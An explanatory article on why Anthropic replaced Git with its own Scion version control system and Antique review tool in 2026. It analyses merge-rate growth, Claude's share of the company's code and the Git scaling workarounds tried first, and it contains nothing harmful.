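# Scion: how Anthropic replaced Git as its code output soared in 2026

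## Version control, and what Scion and Antique replaced

Scion is a version control system that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, built in 2026 to replace Git for its main code repository. Version control systems record every change to a body of code and let many authors combine their work, and Git is the one that most programmers use. Anthropic (2026) described the project in an engineering post on 13 October. A team of seven, with Claude's help, built Scion and a code review tool called Antique, and moved the company onto them in five months. The software engineer Steve Newman (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Scion* that a similar project at Google took more than four years, though he thinks Google had the harder job. Anthropic switched because Claude was writing code so fast that the number of changes the company accepted rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a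 day in September, and its Git setup could not keep up.

Almost every software organisation of more than a few people uses version control, as Google notes in its book *Software Engineering at Google*. Newman compares it to Google Drive, with code in place of documents. A shared drive keeps the latest copy of each file and perhaps a few older ones, whereas a version control system keeps states of the whole project. Each state has a note from its author about what changed, and a programmer can go back to last Tuesday's version of everything at once. Meta (2022) lists three duties for source control (another name for version control) inside a company: storing the code that developers are still working on, storing the history of all code, and supplying code to the services that build and test it.

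### One small edit, from start to finish

Git's official book gives the example of a project whose top directory contains a README, a file named Rakefile and a subdirectory named lib. Suppose lib contains one file of code, which prints an error message with a typo that a programmer wants to correct.

She already has the files on her machine because she has done a checkout, which means that Git has put the files of one version where she can open them. She starts a branch, a line of work separate from the main one. In Git a branch is little more than a name attached to the latest version in that line, so starting one costs almost nothing. She edits the file and then commits, that is, she has Git record the new state of the project. Git does so in four steps:

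1. It stores the new text of the file as a blob, an object that holds file contents and nothing else. Git computes the blob's identifier from the contents, so the same contents always get the same identifier.
2. It writes a new tree for lib. A tree is Git's record of a directory: a list of the names in it, each with the identifier of a blob or of another tree. The file's identifier has changed, so the old list will no longer do.
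3. It writes a new tree for the top directory, since lib's identifier has now changed as well. The entries for README and Rakefile still point to the blobs that Git already had.
4. It writes a commit, which contains the identifier of the top tree, the identifier of the parent commit (the version she started from), her name, the time and her message. The branch name then moves to this commit.

So a one-letter correction produces four new objects, or thirteen if the file is ten directories down. Git never alters an object after creating it, as *Git's Core Data Model* explains, so even "amending" a commit means making another one.

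It is easy to picture a commit as a list of edits, but that picture is wrong for Git. Each commit points to a tree that captures the repository "in one complete snapshot", in the words of O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Basic Git Concepts*. When somebody wants to see what a commit altered, Git compares its tree with the parent's tree and skips every directory whose identifier is the same in both. (Scion does it the other way round and records the list of altered files.)

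So far everything has happened on the programmer's own machine. Next she pushes her branch, which copies the new objects to a repository she shares with her colleagues, and opens a pull request, a request to add her work to the main branch. On a service such as GitHub, this is a web page that shows the differences line by line and lets colleagues comment. A colleague reads it, perhaps asks for a clearer error message, and approves. Meanwhile, a continuous integration (CI) server checks out her branch, builds the program, runs its tests and posts the result on the same page.

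The last step is the merge, which accepts her change into the main branch. If nobody else has changed the main branch since she began, Git can move the name "main" forward to her commit. In a busy project, somebody usually has. Git then finds the latest commit the two branches share, works out what each side has changed since, and combines the changes in a merge commit, which has two parents instead of the usual one. If both sides changed the same lines, there is a conflict, and somebody has to choose between them. Anthropic's daily figures count merges, so they leave out abandoned branches and count a corrected typo the same as a new feature.

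### Why a clone holds the whole history

Cloning a repository means copying it. A full Git clone copies every commit back to the first, along with all the trees and blobs those commits point to, which seems like a lot to download for a small change such as fixing a typo.

Git keeps the whole history on the programmer's disk so that she can work without a server. Suppose she is on a train with no signal and wants to find out who last changed a certain line, using Git's "blame" command. Git starts at the newest commit and goes from parent to parent, comparing the file at each stage, until it reaches the commit where the line first appeared, which might be from last week or twelve years ago. She can only be sure of an answer if the whole chain is already on her disk. The same is true of comparing two old versions or checking one out. Git can also make cut-down clones, but these give up some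 of this independence.

Linus Torvalds wrote Git in 2005 to replace BitKeeper, an earlier distributed system, for work on the Linux kernel. Cursor's *Git at any scale* recounts that the kernel has many maintainers, each looking after a different part. *Rethinking Version Control for an Agentic World* describes them as geographically scattered, working independently and merging from time to time. No single company ran a server for all of them, and Git didn't require one. Each maintainer could commit, branch and read history alone, then exchange work with the others later. It also helps that Git computes identifiers from contents, because two people with the same commit identifier can tell that they have the same files and history.

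Few companies work like that. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, calls Git's distributed nature more of a hindrance than an advantage today. But Anthropic's post, in a passage that Newman quotes, calls the complete, self-contained clone the right design "for the vast majority of repositories". The two views are closer than they sound. A company with a small repository may never use the independence that Git offers, but its full history downloads in moments, so cloning all of it is little burden, though the burden grows with the size of the repository.

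The older alternative is a centralised system such as Subversion, where one server holds the history and users have only the files of the version they are working on. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, thought Scion sounded a lot like Subversion reinvented. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) similarly describes Scion as giving up offline independence in return for shared infrastructure and less local data. When readers on the forum Hacker News asked about the missing offline support, one of Scion's engineers answered, in a reply Willison quotes, that Claude is by far the heaviest user and has to be online anyway.

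### One repository for a whole company

Anthropic keeps its code in a monorepo, a single repository that holds most or all of a company's code. Google and Meta do too. Meta's *Branching in a Sapling Monorepo* (2025) describes engineering teams that all share one large repository.

The obvious alternative to a monorepo is to give each team or product its own repository. Each repository then has fewer files and contributors and grows more slowly, as GitHub's *Git's database internals V* (2022) explains, but the repositories still depend on one another's source code at build time. If forty teams use the same date-formatting function and its owners need to change how it works, the owners publish a new version and each team adopts it when it gets round to it. Several versions stay in use for months, and a security fix has to reach every one of them. In a monorepo, the owners can update the function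 and all forty places that call it in one change, and CI can test everything together.

CodeRabbit's *The case for monorepos, and what they cost you* (2026) also argues that in a monorepo a fix has to be made only once, and a change that would break another team's service fails at review, when it might otherwise fail silently weeks later. The drawback is that a bad change to the shared main branch affects every team, so CodeRabbit concludes that code review has to catch it first. CodeRabbit sells code review and benefits from that conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound.

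Git has a further problem. Cloning copies a whole repository, so when one repository holds all of a company's code, every full clone includes every team's history. A programmer who makes a full clone to fix a typo downloads years of other people's work. An engineer on the source control team at the data company Databricks, who blogs as typesanitizer, writes in *An outsider’s perspective on Scion and Mononoke* that they know of no huge monorepo where the user's machine and the server are really equals, as Git's design assumes. By that account, Scion's reliance on a central server is normal for a repository of its kind.

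### Git and GitHub, Scion and Antique

Git is a program that can run on a laptop that has never been online. GitHub is a service that hosts copies of Git repositories and adds tools around them. GitButler, a company that makes a Git client, says that "GitHub is where people collaborate, not where people work". Pull requests are a feature of GitHub. Git stores four types of object (blobs, trees, commits and tags, which label particular versions), and none of them is a pull request. The hosting service keeps the record of comments, approvals and the green tick from CI.

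At Anthropic, Scion replaced Git, which stores versions of the code and serves them on request. Antique replaced pull requests, in which someone reviews a change and decides whether to accept it. The headline of TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system because Claude* (2026) is accurate about Scion but could easily leave readers thinking there was only one new system.

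The chart of daily merges in Anthropic's post, which Willison reproduces with his own notes, divides each day's total into pull requests and "antique change requests". Antique change requests first appear in late May, overtake pull requests in mid-June and have almost entirely replaced them by mid-July. These dates show when the review tool changed, but not necessarily when any given team stopped using Git underneath, because a company could in principle change one and keep the other.

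Anthropic says that in the same five months it also built code search, an access management system that controls who can do what with the code, and new ways of managing and merging ("landing") large numbers of reviewed changes. Companies pay hosting services mostly for review, search, permissions and merging. "GitHub replacement" is therefore a misleading description of Scion alone but a fair one of the whole set, which also replaces Git.

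Thomas Dohmke (2026), who also expects AI to write most code, predicts in *How Version Control Will Evolve for the Agent Boom* that Git will last another twenty years because so much else depends on it. He thinks the hosting around Git has to change instead. Dohmke used to run GitHub and now has a company in this business, so he is not neutral. His forecast is compatible with Anthropic's decision because Anthropic was choosing for one very large repository whose users all work for the same company.

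Anthropic still works with GitHub on its customers' behalf. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) reports on a product that reviews, fixes and approves pull requests on GitHub under policies that the customer's team sets. Antique also deals with code review, but it is internal to Anthropic.

Anthropic considers Scion unsuitable for general use and will not release it as open source, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reinvents Source Control As Claude Floods the World With Code* (2026). The company still published its account because it expects others to run into the same problem. Huxiu's *刚刚，Anthropic 宣布弃用Git，统治编程20年的工具顶不住AI了* (2026), a Chinese report that appeared the day after Anthropic's post, gives the timeframe as six to twelve months.

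## January to September 2026: how fast merged code grew

Anthropic's chart of daily merges runs from January to September 2026. Willison had Claude add the release dates of the company's models to his copy.

In January, Anthropic merged about 1,000 changes on a typical weekday. That number rose slowly to about 3,000 by late May, then faster, reaching 6,000 to 8,000 by mid-July. Merges dropped to fewer than 1,000 a day at the end of July, in a period labeled "Quiet week" on the chart. They then rose steeply, to over 10,000 a day by mid-August and about 17,000 in early September. On Wednesday 9 September, Anthropic merged 30,401 changes, the most on any day in the chart.

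All of these numbers except the last are approximate. Most are for weekdays, and Anthropic merges less at weekends, so averages over whole weeks are lower. This is partly why Anthropic gives an average of about 2,500 for May, although weekdays were near 3,000 by the end of the month.

### Was 30,000 a day an average or a peak?

Anthropic writes that in May it "averaged around 2,500 code changes merged per day" and that "as of September, we merged over 30,000 per day". The May number is an average, but the wording leaves unclear whether the September number is too. Much of the press treated it as one. Huxiu gives 30,000 as the daily average for September and calculates that Anthropic accepted a change every 2.8 seconds, day and night. TechSpot treats the two numbers as comparable in a subheading that has merges rising from 2,500 a day to 30,000 in four months.

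If the chart covers all of September, 30,000 can't be the month's average, because no day exceeded 30,401. Even if Anthropic had matched that record on 29 days and merged 17,000 changes on the other, the average would have been only 29,954. The actual month had eight weekend days, and its first weekdays were far below the record.

The peak was most likely 30,401, since that closely fits "over 30,000", but the bars might stop soon after 9 September, in which case the rest of the month could have been busier. Anthropic also says, in a passage that Newman quotes, that the volume of code merged per day rose "by 10x" during the move to Scion. Ten times May's average would be 25,000. A September average between 17,000 and 25,000 therefore seems plausible, though Anthropic hasn't published one. At 17,000 a day, a merge happens about every five seconds.

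Dividing September's peak by May's average gives a twelvefold rise, while using 17,000 instead gives a rise of just under sevenfold.

### Was the growth exponential?

People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, which means that it always takes equally long to double. If merges go from N₁ to N₂ in a time t, the doubling time T is

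T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. From early January to late May is about 20 weeks, and weekday merges went from 1,000 to 3,000. The logarithm of 3 is about 1.10 and that of 2 about 0.69, so merges doubled every 12.6 weeks, or roughly every three months.

From May to September the doubling time was much shorter. Going from 2,500 to 30,000 in about 17 weeks means doubling a little faster than every five weeks, but this overstates the growth because it compares an average with a peak. Using 17,000 in early September, about 16 weeks after the middle of May, gives a doubling time of a little under six weeks. Comparing weekdays with weekdays (3,000 in late May, 17,000 in early September) also gives between five and six weeks, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the 30,000 figure. Weekly growth rose from about 6% to between 13% and 16%.

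Merges therefore didn't grow at one steady exponential rate. To go from 1,000 per weekday in early January to 17,000 in early September at a constant rate, they would have had to double about every eight and a half weeks, reaching about 5,200 by late May, but the actual figure then was 3,000. If the pace up to late May had continued, Anthropic would have reached only about 6,500 by early September.

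Here is the same calculation for shorter stretches, taking 7,000 as the figure for mid-July:

| Stretch | Merges per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Early January to late May | 1,000 to 3,000 | about 13 weeks |
| Late May to mid-July | 3,000 to 7,000 | about 6 weeks |
| Mid-July to mid-August | 7,000 to 10,000 | about 9 weeks |
| Mid-August to early September | 10,000 to 17,000 | 3 to 4 weeks |

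The quiet week between mid-July and mid-August probably explains most of the contrast between the slow growth in the second-to-last row and the fast growth in the last. Over the seven weeks from mid-July to early September, merged code doubled about every five and a half weeks, almost the same rate as in the seven weeks before. The year therefore looks like two periods of exponential growth, with the faster one starting around the end of May. A smoothly accelerating curve would fit about as well, since five rounded readings aren't enough to distinguish the two.

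### Claude's share of the code, and code per engineer

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how far AI is speeding up the company's work, puts Claude's share of the company's merged code in the low single digits before February 2025. That month, Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude's share was over 80%.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and later said that this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disagreed in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, and much more on a minority of teams. It thought the share was probably closer to 90% if one counted all useful code, including single-use scripts.

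Anthropic's essay makes the same distinction in a footnote. The company's leaders had put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, whereas the figure of over 80% covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic calls the lower figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and because the unattributed lines include files that other programs generated. People were therefore typing less than the remaining fifth.

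The latest figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code comes from the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026), a profile of the coding agent, the filing says that Claude wrote over 90% of internal code contributions in September and that the average engineer's daily volume of code in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news brief, gives the same two figures from an amended version of the filing. Neither figure counts merges, and the September merges in Anthropic's chart still seem to be the latest that the company has published.

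The 45 is surprisingly high even compared with Anthropic's earlier figures. Lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, according to *When AI builds itself*. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself and engineers no longer had to copy and paste its suggestions. They rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, puts the figure at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

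The multiple rose from 2.5 to 8 in two quarters, or by a factor of about 1.8 per quarter. Another quarter at that pace would have brought it to about 14, but Anthropic reported more than 45. If the figures are comparable, code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second quarter and the third, doubling about every five weeks. Merges doubled at close to that rate over the summer, so the code-per-engineer figures add some support for the acceleration seen in the merge chart.

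These figures may not be quite comparable. The earlier multiples are for merged lines per "active contributor", which Kwa explains as anyone who has authored a change in the past twelve months. Press accounts of the filing refer to engineers and to code contributed to the codebase. A change in who or what Anthropic counts could account for part of the jump. Kwa also points out that the second-quarter figure may cover only about half the quarter. If so, the growth took somewhat longer, and the doubling time would be nearer six or seven weeks.

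According to the filing's figures, the average engineer contributes 45 times as much code as in 2024, and Claude writes over 90% of it. If Claude's share is exactly 90%, the other 10% is about four and a half times everything the average engineer contributed in 2024, which is too much to type by hand. The remainder could be smaller, but it probably consists largely of generated files and of Claude's code that Anthropic failed to attribute, as the essay's footnote suggests. Claude's share is also of little use for tracking future growth, since it can't rise by more than ten percentage points however much code Claude writes.

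### Why the growth sped up

The bend in late May coincides with the arrival of both Antique and new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the first full releases in a stronger class of models.

Willison guesses that this stronger class was a key factor. He notes that his dates are public release dates and that Anthropic's staff may have had the models earlier. Staff did have early access to at least one, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class. Anthropic's essay marks internal access to it separately from its release on 7 April, and Kwa associates it with the jump in lines per person in the first quarter.

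Lines per person more than doubled from the last quarter of 2025 to the first of 2026, but daily merges kept climbing slowly until late May. This is a problem for the simple form of Willison's explanation, because if a Mythos-class model was enough to make merges take off, they should have taken off in the spring. Willison's version of the chart also marks nine model releases over eight months, so a bend almost anywhere would have been near one.

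Anthropic offers a different explanation, which is that its work is no longer limited by writing code but by tools built for human scale. It says the "latent demand for merging code is practically infinite" and that each bottleneck it removes leads at once to more code. *When AI builds itself* describes one such bottleneck: as Claude produced more code, people couldn't review it fast enough. The essay connects this with Amdahl's law, a computing rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts set the pace. A new review tool arrived at the bend, as one would expect if review had been holding merges back.

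This would also explain the spring, when engineers with Mythos Preview could have been writing far more code per person while the number of changes that passed review rose only slowly, with more lines in each.

The supply of changes can't literally have been "practically infinite", because somebody has to want the changes and computing power costs money. The claim is also hard to test without knowing how many finished changes were waiting at any time. Merges kept doubling every five or six weeks for more than three months, so the supply must have been growing. If Antique had only released a backlog, merges would have jumped and then levelled off. Most likely, better models increased the supply and better tools let more of it through, but the chart can't show how much each contributed.

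*When AI builds itself* reports that GitHub, the world's largest code host, received about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. GitHub's users don't have Antique, so this fourteenfold rise suggests that much of the growth at Anthropic had a cause that other programmers shared, probably the models. The comparison is loose, because commits aren't merges and coding agents may commit more often than people do.

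Another possible explanation is that the changes got smaller. If Antique made it easier to submit work in small pieces, engineers and agents might have split what used to be one pull request into three change requests, tripling the count without writing any more code. The timing fits this explanation well, since merges roughly doubled between late May and mid-July, when Antique replaced pull requests.

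Even if that whole increase came from splitting, the switch between tools could explain almost none of the growth after mid-July. Nearly all merges were already Antique change requests by then, yet merges rose from about 7,000 to 17,000 by early September. Splitting could have kept increasing for other reasons, but the figures for code per engineer make that unlikely to be the main cause. By a rough reading of the chart, Anthropic merged about four times as many changes in the third quarter as in the second, while lines per engineer rose more than fivefold. Unless the number of engineers fell, the average change got bigger.

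The same figures are evidence against hiring as the main cause. Hiring more engineers would increase the total amount of code merged, but not the amount merged per engineer.

### Weekends and the quiet week

Newman reproduces the chart with a caption saying he was surprised that Anthropic slows down on the weekend. Claude works on weekends too, so if it chose its own tasks and merged its own changes, about as much code would be merged on a Saturday as on a Tuesday. The dips suggest that a large part of the work still waits for a person, either at the start, when someone gives Claude a task, or at the end, when someone approves the result. The chart doesn't show which, because a change that Claude finished on Saturday and a colleague approved on Monday counts as Monday's.

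Merges fell even more sharply in the quiet week, from between 6,000 and 8,000 on a weekday to below 1,000 a day. That is a drop of more than four-fifths, to less than Anthropic merged on an ordinary weekday in January. Neither the chart's label nor Willison's description explains why. The week came just after the release of Claude Opus 5 on Friday 24 July, so the company may have taken a break after a big launch. If so, more than four in five merges depended on people being at work. Anthropic may instead have had a code freeze, in which a company stops accepting most changes for a while, perhaps to keep its systems stable or to move between them. In that case, the drop is almost no evidence of whether Claude could have kept going alone. The ordinary weekends are better evidence, because a freeze is unlikely to explain all of them.

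Other evidence from Anthropic also suggests that people play a large part in starting the work. *When AI builds itself* describes engineers as directing and reviewing while Claude does most of the writing. People supply the goal but no longer the method. One employee quoted there had not written any code for about five months. In mid-September, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Claude therefore didn't lead about three-quarters of that work, in the same month that it wrote over 90% of the code. Writing code is separate from deciding what to write, and the merged code counted in the chart requires both.

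### What a merge count leaves out

Besides ignoring the size of a change, a merge count includes mistakes. If an engineer merges a change that breaks something, merges a second to undo it, and then merges a working version, the chart shows three merges where a more careful engineer would have needed one. Such mistakes inflate the count more when a company does more of its testing after merging, as TechSpot says Anthropic now does, because more faulty changes are merged and then repaired.

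Large clean-ups can raise the count too. *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software uses Claude) a thousand times rarer. The one engineer overseeing the project estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Anthropic merged each fix separately, this project added about a third as many merges as the whole company made on an average day in May. The fixes were clearly worth making, but they aren't equivalent to 800 new features, and nobody would have asked an engineer to spend four years on them.

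Much of the new code is probably work that was never worth a person's time before. In a 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work people did with Claude's help was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Kwa gives examples from METR of what he calls barely useful code, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, or code that redoes a project's entire statistical method for one check. Each has some value, or people wouldn't bother, but much less per line than the code they would have written by hand.

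Counting lines would account for the size of changes, but a good part of an increase in lines can be padding. Kwa discusses a METR experiment from early 2025 that randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. Among the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds, finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when AI was allowed. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise at Anthropic, because Claude was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and he has the impression that newer models are not much wordier. Anthropic says that eightfold growth in lines is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks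 the true figure was somewhat lower.

Counting merges and counting lines can also give different growth rates for the same period. Early in 2026, gu-log's *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026), a blog post about a new feature for measuring Claude Code's contribution, relayed Anthropic's figure that its engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day with the tool. Kwa's figure for the last quarter of 2025 is a 150% increase in lines per person. The two figures probably have different starting points, but if they are roughly comparable, the increase in merges was less than half the increase in lines.

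The value of a change has little effect on the load it puts on Anthropic's source control. The system has to store every change, combine it with everyone else's and deliver the result to the machines that test it, even if the change is pointless. On the day with 30,401 merges, Git had to handle all of them.

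## Why Git no longer coped, and the repairs tried first

Most of Git's load at Anthropic came from machines reading code, especially the CI machines that build and test it, and only a small part came from merges. Newman quotes company figures that put the main branch's history at almost 100 GB and a compressed working copy (the files of a single version, without the history) at over 25 GB. By the same figures, CI performs about 25 million checkouts a day, and developers' machines, agents' sandboxes and research jobs add more.

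### The 600-petabyte estimate

Spread evenly over a day, 25 million checkouts is about 290 a second. If every one of them downloaded a complete compressed working copy, the traffic would be

25 million × 25 GB = 625 million GB a day

or 625 petabytes. That is about 7.2 terabytes a second, enough to fill 5,800 network connections of 10 gigabits a second each, day and night.

Anthropic says its checkouts would need "over 600 PB" if "fetched naively". TechSpot points out that this was not the actual traffic. That must have been lower, because Anthropic was already using several methods to download less.

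Anthropic's estimate of 600 petabytes uses the size of a working copy, which leaves out the history. A normal Git clone includes the history, so 25 million full clones would come to about 2,500 petabytes a day.

At September's merge rates, 25 million checkouts is roughly 800 to 1,500 for every merged change. The number is so high because CI usually divides the tests for one change among many machines, and each machine needs the code. CI also retests a change whenever the author revises it, and it tests changes that are never merged.

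Git's design suits a programmer who clones a repository once and keeps it for years. She downloads 100 GB on her first day and perhaps a few megabytes each morning after that, so by the end of the year the first download hardly matters. A CI job often starts on a machine with no copy of the code, runs for a few minutes and leaves nothing behind, so the next job has to download everything again.

Earlier trouble with Git in large repositories was mostly different from Anthropic's. Dropbox moved to Git in 2014 and began combining its repositories into one. *Speeding up a Git monorepo at Dropbox with &lt;200 lines of code* (Shah, 2020) describes how Git then slowed down in proportion to the number of files, worst of all on the Macs that most of Dropbox's engineers used. Improvements to Git and a small wrapper written by Dropbox were enough to fix this. But Dropbox needed Git to run faster on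 machines that already had the code, whereas Anthropic had to get the code onto machines that didn't.

### Downloading less of the repository

Anthropic tried shallow clones, sparse checkouts, promisor remotes, snapshots in blob storage and internal mirrors, according to TechSpot. All of these are standard for large Git repositories.

A shallow clone leaves out old history by downloading only the latest commits, up to a depth the programmer sets. With a depth of one, a job at Anthropic would download about 25 GB and skip most of the 100 GB of history. This is the biggest single saving, but it only reduces the company's total to the 600-petabyte estimate.

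Shallow clones also become less useful as merges become more frequent. To work out what a branch has changed, Git needs the commit where the branch left the main line, and a clone that is too shallow won't contain it. Suppose a job downloads the latest 1,000 commits, and each merge adds one. In January, when Anthropic merged about 1,000 changes on a weekday, those commits covered a whole day. At 17,000 merges a day, they cover less than an hour and a half, so the clone won't contain the starting point of a branch created a few hours earlier. The job then has to fetch more history from the server.

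A sparse checkout writes only selected directories to disk. A job that tests the billing code, for example, may need only the billing directory and a few shared ones, which might be a twentieth of the repository. This alone doesn't reduce the download, because an ordinary clone fetches every object before Git selects the files to write.

To save on the download as well, Git needs a promisor remote, a server that can supply missing objects later so that a clone can start out incomplete. A common kind of incomplete clone is the "blobless" clone, which has all the commits and trees but no file contents, or blobs. When a command needs a missing blob, Git fetches it from the server. Combined with a sparse checkout, a blobless clone downloads file contents only for the chosen directories. If each job needed a twentieth of the repository, 625 petabytes would become about 31.

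For a smaller company that can be enough. Linear, which makes software for planning and tracking work, used sparse and blobless checkouts to speed up its CI, as Galbraith reports in *CI is changing* (2026). This was one of twelve repairs that together cut the wait on a pull request to about five minutes, even though Linear had quadrupled its number of tests.

At Anthropic's size these methods still leave a lot of work, because someone has to decide which directories each job needs. This is difficult in a monorepo, where the billing code may call a date function that calls code in a directory nobody in billing has heard of. The build fails if the list leaves out a directory it needs, so teams may add extra directories to be safe, which reduces the saving.

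Fetching on demand also turns one large download into many small ones. The "blame" command, for example, reads old versions of a file, which are already on disk in a full clone but may have to be fetched one at a time in a blobless clone. If a file has 300 versions and each request takes a twentieth of a second, the user waits 15 seconds, and the server handles 300 requests that a full clone would have avoided.

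A blobless clone doesn't avoid the growth in history, either. Correcting one letter in a file ten directories down creates thirteen objects, as the first section explained, and only one of them is a blob. At 30,000 such changes a day, Git would create 390,000 objects a day, and a blobless clone with full history would still include 360,000 of them. Git can also leave out old trees, but then it has to fetch those on demand too.

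Microsoft avoided the problem of choosing directories when it moved the Windows code to Git. GitHub's *The Story of Scalar* (2022) describes the tool Microsoft built for this, VFS for Git, which shows programs what looks like a complete set of files but downloads each file only when a program reads it. The drawback is that a program has to wait for the network the first time it opens each file.

### Snapshots and mirrors

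The remaining two repairs reduce the load on the central Git server by putting copies of the repository elsewhere, but they don't make the repository smaller.

When a machine fetches from a Git server, the server has to work out which objects the machine lacks and pack them up. This takes processing time and memory as well as bandwidth. Anthropic avoids most of that work by using seeds, which are ready-made copies of the repository kept in blob storage, a service for holding large files. A new machine downloads a seed and then fetches from Git only the changes made since that copy.

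A seed helps less as more changes merge after it is made. With a new seed every six hours, a machine could be up to 625 merges behind at May's rate of 2,500 a day, and up to 7,500 behind at 30,000 a day. To get back to 625, Anthropic would have to make a new seed every half hour. Even then, each machine without its own copy would have to download the seed, so seeding mostly changes where the bytes come from.

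A mirror is a complete copy of the repository on another Git server, which answers requests in place of the central one. At the peak, Anthropic ran several hundred. Split across 300 mirrors, for example, CI's 290 checkouts a second would come to about one per second for each mirror. Serving a full 25 GB working copy every second would fully use a connection of 200 gigabits a second, so even 300 mirrors would have struggled without the methods for downloading less.

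Mirrors work well for reading because any of them can answer a request. If checkouts double, the company can double the number of mirrors and keep the load on each the same. Merges can't be divided this way, because every mirror needs every merge to stay current. With 300 mirrors, 2,500 merges a day require 750,000 updates, and 30,000 merges require nine million.

It gets worse if checkouts rise in step with merges, as one would expect when CI tests every change. Let m be the number of merges a day, c the number of checkouts for each merge and r the number of checkouts that one mirror can serve in a day. The company then needs n = cm/r mirrors, and the number of updates is

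n × m = cm²/r

Seven times as many merges therefore require seven times as many mirrors and 49 times as many updates. This is a simplification, since a mirror can collect several merges in one fetch and the company can buy bigger servers. But each added mirror creates more work, and how much depends on the merge rate.

Updating the mirrors is hard because hundreds of servers must be kept up to date at once. The size of the updates matters little, since most changes are small and a day's merges contain very little data compared with a day's checkouts. A mirror that is a minute behind lacks one or two changes at 2,500 merges a day, but about 20 at 30,000. A CI job that has to test one of those missing changes must either wait or go to the central server, which the mirrors were supposed to protect.

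The central server also has to supply the mirrors. If each of 300 mirrors fetches once per merge, the central server handles about nine fetches a second at May's rate and over 100 at 30,000 merges a day. Mirrors can copy from other mirrors, but then a change takes longer to reach all of them.

With that many servers, at least one nearly always has a problem. If each of 300 mirrors is out of date only 1% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are current only about 5% of the time. Faster merging makes it harder to keep each mirror up to date. In the passage Newman quotes, Anthropic says the workarounds "bought us time" but grew harder to operate as the merge rate rose.

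### The test selection service

A month before the Scion post, Anthropic described a similar sequence in its CI system. *Agentic coding is straining CI* (14 September 2026) reports that the number of CI jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and that the company had to patch its test selection service three times before it found a lasting solution.

Test selection, or test impact analysis, means working out which tests a change could affect, so that CI can skip the others. If a programmer corrects an error message in the billing code, the billing tests may be enough. If she changes a date function that forty teams use, CI has to run the tests of all forty. The test selection service has to finish quickly, because the tests can't start until it does.

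Anthropic's service couldn't keep up with the number of jobs. Galbraith, whose company Depot sells CI services, says Anthropic often reran tests unnecessarily. If so, those tests added to the overload, since they took up the same machines as the necessary ones.

*Anthropic 7人团队使用Claude以5个月时间重造全新源码系统Scion* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news brief, lists the repairs in order. The team first added processing capacity, then split the work among several worker processes, and then tried restarting the service every day. (A daily restart usually helps when a program accumulates something as it runs, often memory, but it doesn't fix the cause.) Finally, one engineer rebuilt the service in three weeks, replacing only test selection, which is one part of CI. The new design cost more to run but was easier to scale, and it stayed stable after some tuning.

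CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months, doubling about every five and a half weeks. Merges doubled at close to that rate over the summer but grew more slowly before then. If the six months ended in mid-September, merges grew about tenfold over the same period, from perhaps 1,700 on a weekday to 17,000. The number of CI jobs per merged change therefore more than doubled, whether because Anthropic had more tests, because agents revised their work more often before merging, or because the service selected too many tests.

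The doubling time also shows why patches wore out so quickly. If the load doubles every T weeks, a repair that lets the system handle k times as much lasts for

T × log₂ k

weeks before the system is back where it started. With T at five and a half weeks, doubling the capacity buys five and a half weeks. Making the system ten times as efficient, which is a very good result for a patch, buys about 18. The same sum applies to Git if checkouts grew in line with CI jobs. A sparse checkout that cuts downloads to a twentieth would last less than six months, and less still if the repository was growing in the meantime.

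Hykes (2026), in *The Great CI Bottleneck of 2026*, makes the same argument about CI in general. He thinks faster machines help "for a little while" but companies need different software. His company, Dagger, makes such software, so he has a reason to say this, but Anthropic's experience with test selection fits his view fairly well. Adding capacity and processes helped only for a time. The lasting fix was a new design, which cost more to run.

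Replacing Git was a much bigger job than replacing the test selection service. One engineer could replace that service in three weeks because other programs only needed its answers, and the answers could keep the same form. Git is on every developer's machine and in every agent's sandbox, and a great many scripts run its commands, so it made sense to try the standard repairs first.

### Companies that stayed with Git

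Anthropic's figures show that its Git setup was becoming too hard to run, but they don't rule out that a different Git setup could have worked. Several other companies have kept Git and changed the systems around or beneath it.

Uber has moved clones to a central service, described in *GitFarm* (2026). Engineers and programs run Git commands through an API, in environments where the repository is already set up, so nobody needs a local copy. This avoids the burden of the first download, and users keep the Git commands they know.

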